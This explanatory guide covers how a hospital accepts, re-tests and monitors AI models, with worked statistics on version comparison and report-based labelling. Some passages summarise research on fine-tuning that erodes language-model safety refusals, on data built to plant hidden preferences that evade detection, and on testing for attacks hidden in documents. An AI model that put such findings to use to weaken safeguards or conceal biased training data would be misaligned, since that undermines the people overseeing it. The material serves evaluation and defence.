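The record should let someone who wasn't involved work out whether the acceptance still applies. The hospital's might look like this:

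| Entry | Haemorrhage model |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | Product version, preprocessing, alarm threshold, processor and number format |
| Tested domain | Adult emergency and ward patients; no contrast dye or recent brain surgery; scanners A and B; slices up to 5 mm |
| Results with uncertainty | Sensitivity 96% on scanners A and B (240 of 250; 95% interval about 93% to 98%); specificity 94% on all scanners (658 of 700; about 92% to 96%) |
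| Conditions of use | A radiologist reads every scan; the network blocks scanner C; staff use the normal reading order when more than 15 scans arrive in an hour |
| Events that end the acceptance | Any change to the entries above, or a monitoring result beyond a stated limit |
| Next review | One year after acceptance, even if nothing seems to have changed |

The 96% is probably slightly too high because the hospital excluded scanner C after seeing its result. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that healthcare organisations publish records of this kind for consequential AI systems, including the conditions and the date or trigger for the next review. A fixed date helps because staff may not notice a gradual change.

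### Events that end an acceptance

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* advises departments to specify in advance which events require a formal reassessment or suspension. Deciding this in advance matters because, once a change has happened, the people who want it have a reason to call it minor.

The hospital's list would include a new version from the supplier, a different processor or number format, a new scanner or scanning protocol, a change in which patients are scanned, and a change in how radiologists use the flags. For a language model, the list would also include fine-tuning, a new prompt and a new tool. A new number format or prompt can change the model's answers, and a new tool lets it take actions that nobody has tested.

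A product can keep its regulatory clearance while its model changes, so the hospital can't rely on that clearance to learn of a new version. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, an authorisation applies to a specified use, population, input and operating environment. But the FDA also lets manufacturers describe certain future changes in a predetermined change control plan, and then make them without a new application.

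### Hosted models that change under the same name

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered under the same name. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing. The June version also tended to add formatting marks around its code, which stopped other software from running the answers directly. An integrator's system could therefore have broken even if the code was correct.

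Diagnostic Imaging's *Key Takeaways from Multiple Radiology Societies on AI Assessment and Integration* mentions a later study in which GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from a radiology training exam fell by 8% between the first month and the third. The article gives no cause for the drop, so it is weaker evidence that the model itself had changed.

Integrators should request a dated version if the supplier offers one, and regularly compare new outputs with those saved on the day of acceptance.

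### Fine-tuning and safety behaviour

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually for a particular job. Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that this can weaken a language model's safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, even when the new examples are harmless. Harmless examples did less damage than deliberately harmful ones.

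*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to severely weaken a model's safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that accept audio. Fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of attacks on their safety training from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The models could still detect harmful requests but often no longer refused them. The 87.12% figure is a worst case with specially selected data, so an integrator's own data would probably do less damage.

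Accuracy tests can easily miss a loss of safety caused by fine-tuning. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples let more than 90% of attacks succeed, while the models still did well on ordinary tasks. *SafeTune* (2026) adds that a single safety benchmark does not reliably summarize a fine-tuned model's safety. An integrator that fine-tunes an accepted model should therefore repeat several different safety tests along with the accuracy tests.

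### Predicting the side effects of training data

Fine-tuning and retesting are expensive, so it would help to know beforehand how training data will change a model. Reading the data may not reveal this. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used training sets designed to give a model a favourite animal, place or politician through examples that appeared unrelated to any of them. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected the bias.

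Their own method works without training the model:

1. Run the original model on the training examples and record its internal values at the end of each one.
2. Average those values.
3. Add a multiple of the average to the model's internal values while it answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", and count how often it names the target.

For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the results were:

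| Target | Named before fine-tuning | Predicted | Named after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions were close for pandas and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. An integrator couldn't choose the multiple that way before training, because it wouldn't know the right answer.

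Ordinary training data, used as a control and not designed to change anything, also cut the model's preference for New York from 75.8% to 0.8%. The method takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, so it could serve as an early warning, but it can't replace a retest.

### Comparing an old version with a new one

Suppose the supplier offers the hospital a new version that it says fixes the problem with scanner C. The hospital runs both versions on its 1,000 stored scans, including those from scanner C:

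| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 907 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 43 |

Accuracy falls by one point, from 93.7% to 92.7%. To judge whether this might be chance, the hospital can use McNemar's test, which considers only the 50 scans on which one version was right and the other wrong:

chi-squared = (30 − 20)² ÷ (30 + 20) = 2.0

If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 16% of the time (p ≈ 0.16). An exact binomial test gives about 20%. Either way, the difference is not statistically significant.

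That doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 0.4. If the two versions are equally accurate but give different results on 5% of scans, the hospital would need about 3,100 scans to have an 80% chance of ruling out, with 95% confidence, a fall of more than one point.

The result also changed for 50 patients, so a radiologist should read the 30 new failures. Suppose 18 of them are missed haemorrhages and 12 are false alarms. Of the 20 corrected results, 4 are haemorrhages that the old version missed, and 16 are false alarms that no longer occur:

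| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages missed, out of 300 | 21 | 35 |
| False alarms, out of 700 | 42 | 38 |

The new version misses far more haemorrhages than the 21 the test plan allows. A split of 18 to 4 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the loss of sensitivity is probably real. The new version also raised fewer false alarms, so little of this loss was visible in overall accuracy.

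The radiologist might also find that all four newly detected haemorrhages came from scanner C, while all 18 new misses came from the other two scanners. The supplier would then have improved the model for one scanner by making it worse for the rest, and the hospital should keep the old version.

### Repeated runs for language models

When a language model's answers vary randomly from run to run, two versions may score differently only by chance. *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an industrial team dealt with this. The team wanted TuringThinker-7B, an internal model already in use, to write better code without losing other abilities. A new version had to improve on two coding tests and fall by no more than one point on two mathematics tests.

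For the coding tests, the team compared versions as follows:

1. Run each version 16 times on every problem and calculate the share of correct answers for each problem.
2. Subtract the old version's share from the new version's, problem by problem.
3. Draw a random set of problems from the list, allowing repeats, and average their differences. Do this 20,000 times.
4. Treat the change as real if the middle 95% of those averages excludes zero.

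On 65 problems from the programming site CodeForces, the average share of correct answers rose from 12.60% to 15.19% between the two versions. Their separate 95% intervals overlapped heavily (6.92% to 18.94% and 8.75% to 22.40%), mainly because some problems are much harder than others. Comparing the versions on the same problems removes that variation, and the gain of 2.59 points was statistically significant.

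The checks for lost abilities were weaker because the team ran each mathematics test only three times. One test was based on AIME, an American competition. If it used one year's 30 questions, which would fit the reported scores, each of the 90 answers was worth 1.1 points, so one answer that was wrong by chance could push the score past the one-point limit. The AIME score rose from 53.33% to 57.78%, and the other mathematics score fell from 93.33% to 93.00%.

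The published comparison also tested a change that added 3,412 training examples, while the production version added 9,697. A buyer who receives such results should ask whether they come from the exact version on offer.

### Choosing between a partial and a full retest

A full retest repeats everything from the installation test to the silent run. The silent run alone takes eight weeks, so the hospital can't do a full retest after every change. A partial retest is reasonable if the hospital can explain why the earlier evidence from the tests it skips still applies, and can check that explanation.

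For example, the supplier might redesign the screen and say the model is unchanged. The stored scans should then get the same scores as before. If the scores differ, the supplier's explanation is incomplete and the hospital needs to test more.

| Change | What still applies | Sensible retest |
|---|---|---|
| New screen layout, same model | Accuracy results, if the stored scans get the same scores | Stored scans, display and error messages |
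| New processor or number format | The criteria and labelled scans | Stored scans, with a review of every changed result, and a load test |
| New scanner | Results for the existing scanners | A local test set and a silent run for the new scanner |
| Different mix of patients | Results for each patient group, if the groups themselves are similar | A new sample that matches the current mix |
| Fine-tuned, retrained or replaced model | The criteria and any test scans that the supplier hasn't seen | Full retest |
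| New prompt or tool for a language model | Evidence about which model it is | Functional tests, attacks hidden in documents and a staged introduction |
| Radiologists stop reading unflagged scans | The measured sensitivity | A new hazard analysis and new criteria, then any tests they require |

Small losses can add up. If the hospital allows each update to lower sensitivity by one percentage point, four updates could take it from 93% to 89%. The hospital should therefore compare every new version with the one it originally accepted, as well as with the previous one.

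The hospital also needs a way to work while it retests. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends a defined procedure for returning to an earlier version or working without AI. If a security update can't wait, the hospital can install it and switch off the flags until the retest is complete.

### Monitoring whether the assumptions still hold

Monitoring can detect unannounced changes by checking whether the assumptions behind the acceptance still hold, for example that the scans resemble the test scans and that radiologists use the flags as planned. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, suggests recording the characteristics of the input data at acceptance. A relevant shift from that baseline could then trigger a new evaluation.

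Monitoring should also detect gradual changes. The hospital's model normally flags about 40 scans a week, and chance typically moves that number by about 6. If the average falls to 36, no single week will look unusual. But after 20 weeks the total will be about 80 flags short, three times the typical chance variation over that period.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used charts based on this idea to monitor two commercial chest X-ray products. The charts adjusted for patients' age and sex and were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result. The researchers replayed past X-rays, and some of them worked for the company whose platform they tested. The platform kept raw data for 30 days, so they could report these results for only one of the two sites. Hospitals should keep monitoring data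 long enough to investigate an alarm.

Luis and colleagues also asked staff to accept or reject the products' findings over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one site and rose at the other. They interpret the rise as a sign of automation bias, but staff may also have learned how the products define each finding. In either case, rising agreement is poor evidence that a model is getting better. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* recommends recording whether a pathologist changed a diagnosis after seeing the AI's output, which would make over-reliance easier to detect.

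### Assess-AI and labels taken from reports

Assess-AI, a registry that ACR (2024) launched in November 2024, monitors imaging models after hospitals start using them. A hospital submits the model's results, details of the scan and patient, and the radiologist's report without identifying information. A language model then reads the report and, in an example from ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, must classify it as "positive" or "negative" for intracranial haemorrhage.

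The registry compares that answer with the imaging model's result. It shows the hospital how often the two agree, alongside figures for the country and for similar hospitals. It also tracks equipment, protocols and software versions, which can help explain a decline. Health Imaging's *Concerns raised over how hospitals can validate radiology AI algorithms* gives the example of a model that does worse after a software upgrade to one portable X-ray unit. The comparisons will improve as more hospitals join. Only four health systems were fully live when Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* appeared.

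Labels taken from reports are cheap, but their errors matter a lot when a condition is rare. Take 20,000 scans a year, 1,000 of them with a haemorrhage, and a detector with 93% sensitivity and 94% specificity. Suppose the language model recognises every reported haemorrhage but also wrongly labels 1% of the other 19,000 reports as positive. That adds 190 false haemorrhages, of which the detector flags about 11. Its apparent sensitivity is then:

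(930 + 11) ÷ (1,000 + 190) = 79%

The detector's real sensitivity is still 93%. The hospital therefore shouldn't compare the registry's figure directly with its acceptance result, though a change in that figure over time may be informative if the labelling method stays the same. It can also review the apparent misses, which would number about 249 a year, or five a week, and 70 of them would be real. The American College of Radiology provides a tool for investigating such disagreements locally.

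*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of labelling model affects a detector's score. It tested a commercial haemorrhage detector on 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The detector scored 0.522 with labels from GPT-4o and 0.571 with labels from a majority vote of nine language models. Its outputs were the same both times, so a hospital that changed its labelling method could mistake the difference for an improvement in the detector.

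Two radiologists also reviewed 1,726 reports, mostly ones where the detector and the labels disagreed. They couldn't classify 236 of them (14%) because the wording was ambiguous or incomplete. The language models often misclassified swelling or bleeding in the scalp as bleeding inside the skull. The radiologists who wrote the reports could see the detector's results, so the labels weren't independent of the detector. The study didn't count the scans that the detector failed to process, which a hospital would need to monitor separately.

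This kind of monitoring depends on radiologists continuing to write the reports. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals can't audit disagreements once AI reports some images alone, and suggests having radiologists read a random selection of them. If the invented hospital did this for unflagged scans, a sample of 500 would contain only about 2 of the 70 haemorrhages the model misses in a year. If the misses doubled, the sample would contain about 4, so detecting the change reliably would take a much larger sample.
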